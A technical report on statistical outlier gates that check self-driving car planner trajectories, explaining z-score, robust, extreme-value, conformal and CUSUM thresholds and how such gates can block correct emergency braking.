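# Statistical outlier gates on self-driving car planners: standard-deviation thresholds and the blocking of correct emergency manoeuvres

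## What a planner gate does and the two ways it can be wrong

A planner gate is a software check in a self-driving car. It sits between the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, and the controls that work the steering and brakes. The gate passes, delays or replaces each new plan. Some gates are statistical and reject a plan when a number computed from it, such as the deceleration, is too many standard deviations from the average for ordinary driving. A software fault can produce such a plan, but so can a correct response to an emergency. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the right response is hard braking, which is rare, so a statistical gate may block the manoeuvre that would have prevented a crash.

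### From sensors to controls

Most self-driving software works as a chain. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) supply raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of vehicles, people and obstacles, and localisation software works out where the car is on its map. The planner uses both to choose a trajectory, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The chain runs many times a second. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, validation is the last step of planning, just before control, and a trajectory usually covers 10 seconds with a point every 0.1 seconds (*Planning component design*).

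In *SafetyNet*, a planning system that Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) drove in San Francisco, each point of a trajectory has seven numbers: two coordinates, heading, speed, acceleration along the direction of travel, curvature, and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Other attributes can be calculated from these. Yaw rate, the speed at which the car rotates about its vertical axis, is speed times curvature. Lateral acceleration is speed squared times curvature, so a bend with a 50 m radius produces 2 m/s² at 10 m/s and 8 m/s² at 20 m/s.

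Autoware's *Trajectory Checker* computes about a dozen such attributes, including steering angle, steering rate and lateral jerk. Its lateral jerk formula leaves out the change of curvature along the path, so a swerve at constant speed scores zero however abrupt it is, and the steering-rate limit has to catch it instead. The checker also compares successive trajectories and, by default, treats the new one as invalid if the path near the car has jumped sideways by more than half a metre since the previous cycle.

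### The z-score gate and the attribute range

To build a z-score gate, engineers take a record of normal driving and compute the mean and standard deviation (SD) of an attribute. A new trajectory with the value x then has the z-score

z = (x − mean) / SD

and the gate flags the trajectory if |z| exceeds a threshold k, such as 3. An attribute-range gate skips this step and compares x with a fixed lower and upper limit. The two designs are closer than they look. A z-score gate on one attribute, with its mean and SD frozen, is an attribute range that runs from mean − k·SD to mean + k·SD. What differs is the origin of the limits, because a range can also come from physics or from a rule.

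In this report's running example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 28.6 m ahead. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a constant deceleration of v²/2d, so the planner requests 400/57.2, or 7 m/s². If the brakes act at once, the car stops after 2.9 seconds, just as it reaches the pedestrian. Suppose that longitudinal acceleration in normal driving has a mean of 0 and an illustrative SD of 0.8 m/s². The request then has a z-score of −7/0.8 = −8.75. With k = 3 the gate flags anything beyond ±2.4 m/s², and it would flag this request even with k = 8. How often correct driving goes beyond k standard deviations depends on the shape of the distribution, which need not be a bell curve.

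Different fixed ranges can give different results for the same request, such as braking at 7 m/s². Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, the toolkit for a benchmark that scores planners, counts a drive as comfortable only if longitudinal acceleration stays between −4.05 and 2.40 m/s² and five other quantities stay within their own limits. Motional set these limits by examining expert drivers' trajectories, and braking at 7 m/s² falls well outside them. Autoware's checker allows it because the default limit is 9.8 m/s² in either direction, roughly what tyres can deliver on dry road.

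### What happens after a flag

The effect of a flag depends on the fallback, which is what the car does when the gate rejects a trajectory. The common fallbacks lead to very different outcomes for the pedestrian.

- Log the flag and pass the trajectory unchanged. This is the default in Autoware's *Planning Validator*, the module that runs the checks above. The car brakes in time.
- Wait for confirmation. Autoware's validator can hold back its error message until several invalid trajectories have arrived in a row. Another design holds back the manoeuvre itself, and then the car covers 2 m for every tenth of a second of waiting.
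- Substitute the last accepted trajectory. The car keeps following a plan that predates the pedestrian. At 20 m/s it arrives in 1.4 seconds.
- Try another trajectory. Vitelli and colleagues generate a set of candidates, including emergency stops, and pick the one closest to the rejected plan that passes the checks. *Mosaic* (2026), a framework that combines several planners, discards the failed plan and moves to the next-best option. This helps the pedestrian only if some candidate brakes hard enough and the gate does not reject that one too.
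- Slow down. Autoware's optional soft stop brakes at 1 m/s² by default, which takes at least 200 m from 20 m/s.
- Stop at once. If the fallback brakes as hard as the rejected plan, the pedestrian is safe and the false alarm costs nothing. The same fallback could be harmful where the planner had correctly chosen to swerve because there was no room to stop.
- Hand over to a person. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of such checks, warn that this can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction. They add that emergency braking, the other common default, may be unsafe on a highway.

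### The doer/checker pattern

These gates are an example of what engineers call a doer/checker design, in which a complex module does the work and a much simpler one confirms that the result is safe to execute. In the Carnegie Mellon University patent *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021) allow the doer to fail in any way, even maliciously, because safety depends on the checker. They argue that this is feasible because checking a path is easier than finding one. A planner has to search an enormous space of possible steering and speed choices, while a checker only has to lay one finished path over a grid map of the surroundings and reject it if it crosses an occupied cell.

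The patent builds on an older pattern, the Simplex architecture, in which decision logic switches from a complex controller to a simple backup. Simplex doesn't check the backup, so the backup has to be highly reliable. Koopman and colleagues give the backup planner its own checker. The car follows the main plan if it passes its check. If it fails, the car follows a safe-stop plan that passes, or else the last stored safe-stop plan that still passes. If there is none, a command applies the brakes and cuts the throttle. The drawback is lower availability, the share of time in which the system keeps driving as intended. If the main planner is unreliable, the car stays safe but keeps stopping or falling back to its degraded mode.

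The pattern is more attractive when the planner is a neural network, because engineers can verify a small checker even when they cannot verify the network. Ferreira and colleagues list what makes neural networks hard to certify in perception: they learn from examples rather than a full specification, their reasoning is opaque, they have too many possible inputs to test, and they can be wrong with high confidence. A learned planner has much the same problems. The checker can also stay in place when the network changes. Autoware keeps validation independent of its planning modules for this reason, and its validator still runs when a learned planner replaces the rule-based one. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes the checker as a deterministic filter on the learned model's proposals.

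Waymo and NVIDIA use versions of it. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories the company's generative model produces. NVIDIA runs a classical safety stack in parallel with the learned driving stack it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. These descriptions don't specify which checks are applied, so they aren't evidence that either company uses statistical gates.

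Vitelli and colleagues tested their neural planner with and without a checking layer, replaying city driving in a simulator where other road users could react. The checker reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, but it also made the car more timid. Cases in which the car lagged well behind the recorded human driver rose from 213.9 to 277.0 per 1,000 miles. In more than 150 miles on public roads, with safety drivers on board, the fallback drove about 7.9% of the time.

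These are strong results, but the checker that produced them is not statistical. The layer in *SafetyNet* tests each plan for predicted collisions, red lights, right of way and the edge of the road, and checks attributes such as acceleration and steering jerk against limits. In the simulations, most of the main triggers concerned the surroundings, such as plans that left the drivable surface or overlapped another road user's predicted position. A z-score gate needs no map or list of obstacles, so it is easy to build and verify, but it measures only how unusual a trajectory is, not whether it is safe.

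### Unusual or usual, right or wrong

A gate that flags unusual trajectories is right when a trajectory is both unusual and wrong, or neither. It makes an error when it flags an unusual trajectory that is correct, or passes a wrong one that is not unusual.

| | Right trajectory | Wrong trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attributes | Correct pass: steady driving on a clear road, z = 0 | Missed fault: the planner fails to register the pedestrian and holds 20 m/s, z = 0 |
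| Unusual attributes | False alarm: braking at 7 m/s² for the pedestrian, z = −8.75 | Caught fault: braking at 7 m/s² for an object that does not exist, z = −8.75 |

The numbers within each row are identical, so any choice of k either allows both the justified emergency stop and the stop for a phantom object or blocks both. Raising k to 9 allows them. The two stops differ only in what is on the road, not in the trajectory. No threshold can catch the missed fault, because holding a constant speed is completely normal driving.

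Ferreira and colleagues similarly argue that inputs to perception networks can be safe when they differ from the training data and dangerous when they resemble it. They prefer to judge a monitor by whether it catches actual errors. The false positive rate is the share of valid cases that the monitor rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of invalid cases that it misses. Sensitivity, the share of wrong trajectories caught, is one minus the false negative rate.

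Planner benchmarks show both kinds of error, although they score driving rather than block it. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a simulated test of difficult situations. The score uses ranges from Motional's benchmark, which were fitted to ordinary human driving, but in Bench2Drive the correct response is often to brake hard or swerve sharply, which falls outside those ranges. A car that stalls at a junction has almost no acceleration, yaw rate or jerk, so it passes every check. Across twenty published planners, higher driving scores tended to go with lower comfort scores (r = −0.73). The planner with the highest comfort score, 51.51, had a driving score of only 30.47, while the planners with the best driving scores had comfort scores near 20.

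The ranges may not explain all of that pattern. An earlier analysis, which the paper cites, found a correlation of 0.97 across eight models between comfort and the time a car spent standing still, and attributed it to programming errors and to scoring by time. Scoring by distance reduced the correlation to 0.06. The argument about hard braking does not depend on those errors, because a range that ends at −4.05 m/s² excludes a 7 m/s² stop however the benchmark adds up its scores.

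False alarms can also happen outside emergencies. *Shift & Drift* (2026) applies the same benchmark to driving from a different region, where the default ranges would have penalised reasonable behaviour. The paper checks this by scoring the recorded human driver, and it widens several limits, raising the longitudinal jerk limit from 4.13 to 6.0 m/s³.

### False alarms and needless braking

A false alarm occurs when the gate flags a correct trajectory. Needless braking, also known as phantom braking, occurs when the car brakes hard with no hazard present, whichever part of the system caused it. People often call both "false positives", but either can happen without the other. A gate that only logs its flags can raise false alarms without affecting the brakes, and a car with no gate can brake needlessly if its radar falsely detects an obstacle.

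A gate can suppress needless braking, as in the lower right cell of the table, where the planner commands braking at 7 m/s² for a phantom object and the gate blocks it. The simulations in *SafetyNet* suggest that this effect can be large, since harsh braking fell from 312.8 to 24.2 events per 1,000 miles with the checking layer on. That count includes every event with jerk below −5 m/s³, so some of the braking that disappeared may have been justified.

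A gate can also cause needless braking if its fallback is to brake. Suppose that on a quiet street the planner correctly moves its path 0.6 m sideways to leave more room beside a parked van. That exceeds Autoware's default limit on the shift between successive trajectories. According to the validator's parameter table, the default response for this one check is to reuse the last valid trajectory with a soft stop, instead of passing the new trajectory along. The car slows although nothing is in its way. Checks that predict collisions carry the same risk. Two planners that *Mosaic* builds on override their own output with braking at 4.05 m/s² when they predict an at-fault collision within 2 seconds at low speed, and a wrong prediction would stop the car needlessly.

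In the pedestrian example, the false alarm stops the car from braking when it should. Counting how often cars on the road brake needlessly therefore does not measure how often a gate raises false alarms.

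## What a threshold in standard deviations guarantees

Setting k = 3 fixes the width of the range that a z-score gate accepts, but the number of correct trajectories the gate flags depends on the shape of the attribute's distribution and on how many decisions the planner makes.

### Flags per hour

If an attribute is normally distributed, the share of values more than k SD from the mean is 2 × (1 − Φ(k)), where Φ(k) is the share of a standard normal distribution below k. At k = 3 this is 0.27%. A planner that decides 10 times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so the gate flags about 97 correct trajectories an hour. At k = 5 the share falls to 0.000057%, or one flag in about 48 hours.

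The more values a gate checks, the more likely it is that at least one will exceed the threshold by chance. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993), a guide for quality-control engineers, gives the probabilities for the upper tail alone. A single normal value lies 3 SD or more above the mean with probability 0.00135. The largest of 40 values does so with probability 0.053, and the largest of 100 with probability 0.126. A planner makes 100 decisions in 10 seconds. Iglewicz and Hoaglin accept loose rules for flagging values that someone will then investigate, but they want any rule for discarding values to be formal and conservative. A gate that replaces a trajectory falls under the stricter requirement, because it discards the trajectory before anyone has time to investigate.

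Most gates check several attributes. With eight independent attributes, each at 3 SD, the chance that at least one exceeds its threshold is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)⁸, or 2.14%, which makes about 770 flags an hour. Engineers would have to raise each threshold to about 3.6 SD to return to the 97 flags an hour that one attribute produces. Real attributes are not independent, since hard braking changes both deceleration and jerk. The true rate would be between 97 flags an hour, if all eight always exceed their thresholds together, and 778, if no two ever do.

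Successive decisions are not independent either, because each new trajectory largely repeats the last one. The stop for the pedestrian takes 2.9 seconds, and a gate at 3 SD would flag all 29 or so decisions in it. This correlation doesn't change the average of 97 flags an hour, but those flags may come from only three or four braking episodes, so the counts are only a guide to how often a driver would notice the gate.

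Correlation also weakens the popular remedy of acting only after several flags in a row. If decisions were independent, three consecutive flags at 3 SD would occur about once in 1,400 hours. But in a real braking episode, the second and third flags almost always follow the first, so the rule delays the gate by two decisions and prevents few false alarms.

### Heavier tails and Chebyshev's bound

Many measured quantities produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution with the same SD would. The Laplace distribution is a simple model of this. It has a sharp peak at the mean and falls off exponentially on both sides, and the share of its values beyond k SD is e^(−√2·k). If the scores of correct trajectories followed this distribution, a gate at 3 SD would flag about 517 correct trajectories an hour, and a gate at 5 SD would still flag about 31.

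Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution with a finite variance. TU Berlin's *Chebyshev's Inequality* derives it from the fact that a non-negative quantity can reach a times its average at most 1/a of the time. Applied to the squared distance from the mean, whose average is the variance, this gives

P(|x − mean| ≥ k·SD) ≤ 1/k²

At 3 SD the limit is one decision in nine, or 4,000 an hour.

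| Threshold | Normal, flags per hour | Laplace, flags per hour | Chebyshev's upper limit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 1,638 | 2,128 | 9,000 |
| 3 SD | 97 | 517 | 4,000 |
| 4 SD | 2.3 | 126 | 2,250 |
| 5 SD | one in 48 hours | 31 | 1,440 |
| 6 SD | one in 14,000 hours | 7.4 | 1,000 |

The normal and Laplace columns are close at 2 SD but differ by a factor of about 1,500 at 5 SD, so a distribution's behaviour near the mean, where nearly all the data lie, is a poor guide to a gate's false alarms. Engineers can check the assumed distribution at moderate thresholds by counting how often an attribute goes beyond them. In 100 hours of driving, a normal attribute would go beyond 5 SD about twice and a Laplace attribute about 3,000 times.

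The request to brake at 7 m/s² for the pedestrian had a z-score of −8.75. How rare that is depends on the distribution. Under the normal distribution, a value that far from the mean should occur once in about 1.5 billion years of driving. Under the Laplace distribution it should occur about every 6.6 hours, and Chebyshev's inequality rules out only rates above 470 an hour. A very large z-score is more often a sign that the normal assumption is wrong than that an extremely rare event has happened.

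Chebyshev's limit is too loose to set a threshold by itself. It is exact only for unusual distributions, such as an attribute that equals its mean eight-ninths of the time and otherwise lies exactly 3 SD above or below it. To guarantee at most one flag an hour from this limit alone, engineers would need k = 190. With the SD of 0.8 m/s² from the pedestrian example, the gate would then allow deviations of up to 152 m/s² either side of the mean, more than fifteen times what tyres can deliver.

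### Several attributes at once

Separate thresholds ignore how attributes vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For a list of attributes x with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records each attribute's variance and how each pair varies together, it is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With one attribute this reduces to |z|. With several, it equals the largest z-score that any weighted sum of the attributes can reach.

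Suppose a trajectory stores the path's curvature and the heading at each point, and a gate computes the yaw rate from the headings. In normal driving, curvature and yaw rate rise and fall together, say with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 SD above their means, the Mahalanobis distance D is about 2.1, which is ordinary. If one is 2 SD above and the other 2 SD below, D is 8.9. The stored curvature then bends one way while the car turns the other, so something has corrupted the trajectory. Separate z-scores with a 3 SD threshold would miss this fault because each value is only 2 SD from its mean.

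The cut-off has to grow with the number of attributes. If the attributes are jointly normal, D² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are attributes. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) uses the square root of that distribution's 97.5% point as the cut-off, which would flag 2.5% of normal driving, or 900 decisions an hour. For eight attributes, a false-alarm rate of 0.27% needs a cut-off of 4.86, and a cut-off of 3 would flag 34% of correct trajectories.

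D is the largest z-score over all weighted sums of the attributes, so it is never smaller than the z-score of any single attribute. The emergency stop at 7 m/s² therefore still has a distance of at least 8.75, whatever its other attributes are.

### Outliers that hide themselves

These calculations take the mean and SD as known, but in practice engineers estimate them from a driving log, which can contain sensor glitches, software faults and emergencies. Such outliers can inflate the SD so much that the threshold misses them, an effect statisticians call masking. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate it with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Recording 6.31 as 63.1 by mistake raises the SD from 0.035 to 25.41 and gives the wrong value a z-score of only 1.79, so a threshold of 2.5 misses it.

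In a small sample, masking can defeat the gate completely. Iglewicz and Hoaglin cite a proof that no z-score in a sample of n values can exceed (n − 1)/√n, so with 10 values a threshold of 3 can never flag anything. A driving log is far too long for that limit to matter, but rare extreme values still widen the range the gate accepts. Suppose normal acceleration has an SD of 0.8 m/s² and one logged value in 10,000 is a glitch of 100 m/s² in either direction. The estimated SD rises to 1.28 m/s², and the 3 SD limit moves from 2.4 to 3.8 m/s². With one glitch in 1,000, the limit reaches 9.8 m/s². The gate would then pass the emergency stop, but only because the glitches had inflated the SD.

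The usual repair is to replace the mean by the median and the SD by the median absolute deviation (MAD). To compute the MAD, take the distance of each value from the median, find the median of those distances and multiply by 1.4826, which makes the result match the SD for normal data. The robust score is then

(x − median) / MAD

In the example with the misplaced decimal point, the wrong value's robust score is 1,277.5, well beyond the cutoff of 3.5 that Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend. Robust scores guarantee resistance to contaminated data, but not a particular false-alarm rate. The breakdown value of an estimator is the share of the data that has to be wrong before the estimate can become arbitrarily bad. It is 0% for the mean and SD, and about 50% for the median and MAD. Werner (2025) notes in the survey *Applications of Robust Statistics in Autonomous Driving* that 50% is also the maximum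 for the usual kinds of estimator.

For several attributes at once, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method does the same job. It searches for the subset of a chosen size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and computes the centre and covariance from only those observations. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) reports that, in a data set of wines with 13 measured variables, the robust distance showed seven clear outliers and the classical distance showed none. It also warns that the chi-square cut-off often flags too many points when applied to robust distances.

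Robust estimates make a gate stricter on emergency manoeuvres because they are barely affected by the extremes of the log, whether those are glitches or correct hard stops. If acceleration follows the Laplace distribution with an SD of 0.8 m/s², the MAD is 0.58, so braking at 7 m/s² scores −12 instead of −8.75. A robust threshold of 3.5 also flags more ordinary driving, at about 990 trajectories an hour, nearly twice as many as the 3 SD threshold on the same distribution. If a car holds a constant speed or stands still for more than half of the log, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined.

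### Thresholds read from the tail

Engineers can avoid assuming the shape of the distribution by using an empirical quantile. They sort the recorded values and put the limit at the value that only a share q of them exceeds. If future driving resembles the log, about the same share of it will exceed the limit, whatever the distribution's shape. Braking and acceleration can have separate limits, which suits driving better than a symmetric range because cars can brake harder than they can accelerate.

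A threshold set from a quantile of logged values is unreliable at very low false-alarm rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), a paper on monitoring data streams, points out that a log of N values cannot support a false-alarm rate below 1/N. At ten decisions per second, one false alarm in 1,000 hours is one in 36 million decisions, so the log would have to cover at least 1,000 hours, and more in practice because neighbouring decisions are correlated. An event missing from the log gets an estimated probability of zero.

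Extreme value theory offers a way to go beyond the log. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, trace it to the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Statisticians then had to find a dike height that waves would almost never exceed, including waves higher than any on record. The theory rests on a theorem about excesses. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level t follow approximately one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, with a scale σ and a shape γ:

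P(x − t > y, given x > t) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

A positive γ means a heavy tail, γ = 0 an exponential tail, and a negative γ a tail that ends at a finite value. In the peaks-over-threshold method, an engineer picks t, fits σ and γ to the N_t values above it, and computes the limit that a share q of all values should exceed:

x_q ≈ t + (σ/γ) × ((q·n/N_t)^(−γ) − 1)

Here n is the number of values in the log. For γ = 0 the formula becomes t + σ·ln(N_t/(q·n)).

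The limit is sensitive to γ. Take a log of 10 hours of driving, or 360,000 decisions, with braking harder than t = 2 m/s² in 1% of them and σ = 0.5 m/s². Suppose the engineers want one false alarm per 100 hours, ten times the length of the log. With γ = 0 the limit is 7.2 m/s², and the emergency stop passes. With γ = −0.1 the limit is 5.2 m/s², and the gate blocks the stop. With γ = 0.1 it is 11.3 m/s², which is more than tyre grip allows. The 3,600 braking decisions might come from only 120 separate episodes, in which case an error of 0.1 in γ would be normal. Tyre grip limits braking, so the true tail has an end, but a log of gentle driving contains little information about where.

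Siffer and colleagues promise control of false alarms without assuming a particular distribution, but they assume that values are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change. A second version of their algorithm allows for slow drift. Neither version updates its fit with flagged values, so a gate that worked this way would not adapt to the emergency stops it rejected. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* uses the same method and tests false-alarm rates of only 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. At 10 decisions a second, even the lower rate would produce 36 false flags an hour.

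### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses an empirical quantile to set a threshold with a proven limit on the false-alarm rate. The engineer uses one part of the data to choose a score for how unusual a trajectory is, such as |z| or the Mahalanobis distance, then computes that score for n other correct trajectories, called the calibration set. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that a new correct trajectory exceeds this threshold with probability at most α.

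The proof needs no assumption about the distribution and holds for small samples. It requires only that the calibration data and the new trajectory are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same idea as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new one) / (n + 1)

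The gate flags the trajectory if p ≤ α. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.27% needs at least 370 calibration trajectories. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the gate never flags anything.

This guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, so a gate that ignored the trajectory and flagged 0.27% of decisions at random would also meet it. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Bates and colleagues find that an "unlucky" calibration set can leave the p-values systematically wrong for everyone who relies on it. If a gate flags anything above the largest of 370 calibration scores, it averages 97 flags an hour across possible calibration sets, but there is about a 13% chance that its true rate is more than double that. A manufacturer would install one calibrated threshold in every car, so an unlucky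 calibration set would affect the whole fleet. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid with a chosen probability for the calibration set the engineer has, though they make the test somewhat less sensitive.

Sharing one calibration set can also raise the false-alarm rate when a gate pools evidence over many decisions. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values. With three new data points for every calibration point, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time, and the rate approaches 50% as new data accumulate.

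### Accumulating evidence over time

Some faults are small but persistent, such as a planner that always brakes slightly too hard. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up evidence over successive decisions. It compares how likely each value is under normal operation, with density f, and under a fault, with density g:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(g(x_t)/f(x_t))), starting from S_0 = 0

Values typical of a fault raise S, and normal values lower it towards zero. The gate raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b, which engineers choose to give an acceptable average time between false alarms. Guo and Su (2025) explain in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that if f and g are known and fixed and successive values are independent, no other test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average detection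 delay.

For a normal attribute and a fault that shifts its mean by 1 SD, each decision adds z − 0.5 to S, with z counted in the direction of the shift. With a threshold of b = 5, the test takes about a second to detect the fault and raises a false alarm roughly every 90 seconds. Raising b to about 13 reduces false alarms to one in 100 hours. The emergency stop adds 8.25 per decision, so S passes 13 on the second decision, a tenth of a second after the planner's first braking command. CUSUM combines evidence from more decisions than a z-score gate when deviations are small, but it flags large deviations almost as quickly as the gate does.

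Guo and Su also show why a single threshold works poorly for driving. They monitored errors in software that predicts the paths of other road users, and found that these fall into a low level and a high level. The high level accounted for between 5.9% and 42.3% of cases, depending on the data set and the prediction model. In motorway data the errors mostly stayed low, with occasional high spells during lane changes and merges, while at city junctions they switched often. A single threshold reacts too slowly in one setting or too quickly in the other. Their version of CUSUM keeps a separate threshold for each level. In simulations where a level tended to persist, it reduced the average delay by 30% to 40% compared with an ordinary CUSUM at the same false-alarm level. When the level never changed, the gain was 4%.

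*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) combines conformal p-values with accumulation to monitor the inputs of driving software. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of slides by Koutsoukos on the same work, uses an emergency braking system as its example. Successive camera images are not independent, so their p-values lose their guarantee. Koutsoukos instead assumes that the images are exchangeable within a short window, which requires sampling much faster than the situation changes. This assumption is least secure in an emergency stop, where braking at 7 m/s² reduces the speed by 0.7 m/s between one decision and the next.

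### The false-alarm rate within emergencies

Every false-alarm rate so far is an average over all driving. Let s be the share of correct decisions that belong to emergencies. Then

overall rate = s × (rate in emergencies) + (1 − s) × (rate in ordinary driving)

Suppose that s, the share of decisions made in emergencies, is 1 in 100,000. This made-up figure would correspond to one three-second emergency in about 80 hours. A gate could flag every correct emergency manoeuvre and 0.269% of ordinary decisions and still have an overall rate of 0.27%, because the emergencies would account for less than half a percent of the permitted false alarms. An engineer who only checked the overall rate against the target would miss the problem.

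Angelopoulos and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The conformal guarantee holds for the weighted average over groups, so the rate within any one group can be worse. They also prove that if the situation includes continuous quantities such as speed and distance, any method that guarantees the rate for every exact situation, under all distributions, must accept every possible value with probability at least 1 − α. A gate with this guarantee and α = 0.27% would pass each trajectory, however wrong, at least 99.73% of the time.

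The workable alternative is to divide driving into a few fixed groups, including one for emergencies, and calibrate a separate threshold for each. The guarantee then holds within every group, but few logs contain enough emergencies to do this. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 0.27% in the emergency group takes at least 370 recorded emergencies. Each emergency counts only once, because the 29 decisions in one stop are nearly copies of each other. With 30 emergencies, the lowest rate the method can guarantee without letting everything through is 1 in 31, or 3.2%.

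The gate also needs input on whether the car is in an emergency to choose the threshold. That input has to come from perception, so a perception error can lead the gate to apply the wrong threshold.

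## Why an unusual decision need not be a wrong one

Whether a gate should block a command depends on how likely the command is to be wrong in the present scene. A z-score measures how many standard deviations the command is from the mean of a reference set, so a correct emergency manoeuvre can have a large z-score because such manoeuvres are rare in that set.

- **Overall rarity** is how seldom the command occurs across all driving. A threshold in standard deviations measures this.
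- **Rarity in the scene** is how seldom the command occurs when the speed, the road and the other road users are as they are now.
- **Fault probability** is the chance that the command is wrong, given the command and the scene. A gate needs this one.

They come apart in four commands that a planner might give at 20 m/s.

| Command | Overall rarity | Rarity in the scene | Fault probability |
|---|---|---|---|
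| Brake at 7 m/s², pedestrian 28.6 m ahead | Very rare | Usual | Low |
| Hold speed, pedestrian 28.6 m ahead | Very common | Rare | High |
| Swerve round the pedestrian into an empty lane | Very rare | Uncommon | Low |
| Brake at 7 m/s², road empty | Very rare | Very rare | High |

Judging commands by how rare they are overall gives the wrong answer for the first three. Judging them by how rare they are in the scene gives the right answer for the first two, but the swerve still looks suspect because most drivers would brake instead.

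### Rarity overall and rarity in the scene

Statisticians use the term contextual anomaly for a value that is normal in one setting and abnormal in another. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020), a survey, gives the example of a daily temperature of 35 °C in Germany, which is normal in summer and anomalous in winter. If temperatures over the year have a mean of 10 °C and an SD of 8 °C, a gate at 3 SD would flag 35 °C in July (z = 3.1) and pass 20 °C in January (z = 1.25).

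Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, trace both errors to the reference distribution. If c stands for the context, the overall distribution is an average over contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | c) p(c) dc

Emergencies have a tiny weight in this average. If they make up one decision in 100,000, as assumed earlier, and half of those decisions call for braking at between 6 and 8 m/s², then such emergency braking accounts for only 1 in 200,000 of all driving decisions. A more powerful model of p(x) would not solve this problem, because it would only estimate that small share more accurately. Wilkinghoff and colleagues make the same objection to the idea that large models will learn context by themselves, since the training objective still rewards a good description of the average.

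The gate has to identify which context the car is in to judge a command correctly. If it accepted any command that fits at least one context, it would allow braking at 7 m/s² on an empty road, because that braking fits an emergency. Requiring a command to fit every context would block every emergency stop.

Suppose the gate can compare a decision with correct responses to the same situation. For a car travelling at 20 m/s with a pedestrian 28.6 m ahead, let those responses have a mean acceleration of −6.5 m/s² and an SD of 1 m/s². The z-score for braking at 7 m/s² changes from −8.75 to −0.5, and the z-score for holding speed changes from 0 to 6.5. The gate then allows the emergency stop and blocks a planner that ignores the pedestrian.

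The improvement depends on where the gate gets its description of the scene. If the perception system falsely detects a pedestrian and passes that detection to both the planner and the gate, the gate will classify hard braking as normal and allow the needless stop. Only a separate source of information about the scene could reveal the error.

### Rare in the scene, but safe

Rare situations are not necessarily dangerous, even when the scene is described correctly. Some methods for scoring driving risk take context into account, such as the Generalized Surrogate Safety Measure, which learns how much space vehicles usually keep in a given situation and scores a gap by how unusually small it is. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, object that such a score can still be high for an infrequent arrangement that is physically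 safe, and moderate for a common one that is hazardous.

Close following is probably a common hazard. In dense traffic, a 20 m gap at 20 m/s may be ordinary. If the car in front brakes at 7 m/s² and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a closing speed of 10.5 m/s.

Li, Zhong and colleagues instead train their score on comparisons, so that it ranks a moment close to a crash as riskier than an earlier moment in the same event, and a dangerous interaction as riskier than a normal one. They tested it as a collision warning on two large datasets of everyday driving, where it gave earlier and more precise warnings than representative older measures. This supports the distinction between rarity and risk, but the evidence comes from a warning system rather than a planner gate, and a blocked stop does more harm than a late or needless warning.

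*Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a driving anomaly by the hazard it leads to. The paper labels simulated drives by whether the car hit something or left the road, on the grounds that bad outcomes are few and easy to list, whereas unusual behaviour can take a new form every time. However, these labels are available only after the event, and a gate has to decide beforehand.

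Rules with fixed limits have the same problem. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) notes that thresholds on signals such as speed and brake pedal use can overstate the risk when a driver has the car under proper control, and understate it when nothing crosses the threshold. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026), simple thresholds on time to collision also tend to produce false positives in complex traffic, even though time to collision depends on the other vehicle as well as the car.

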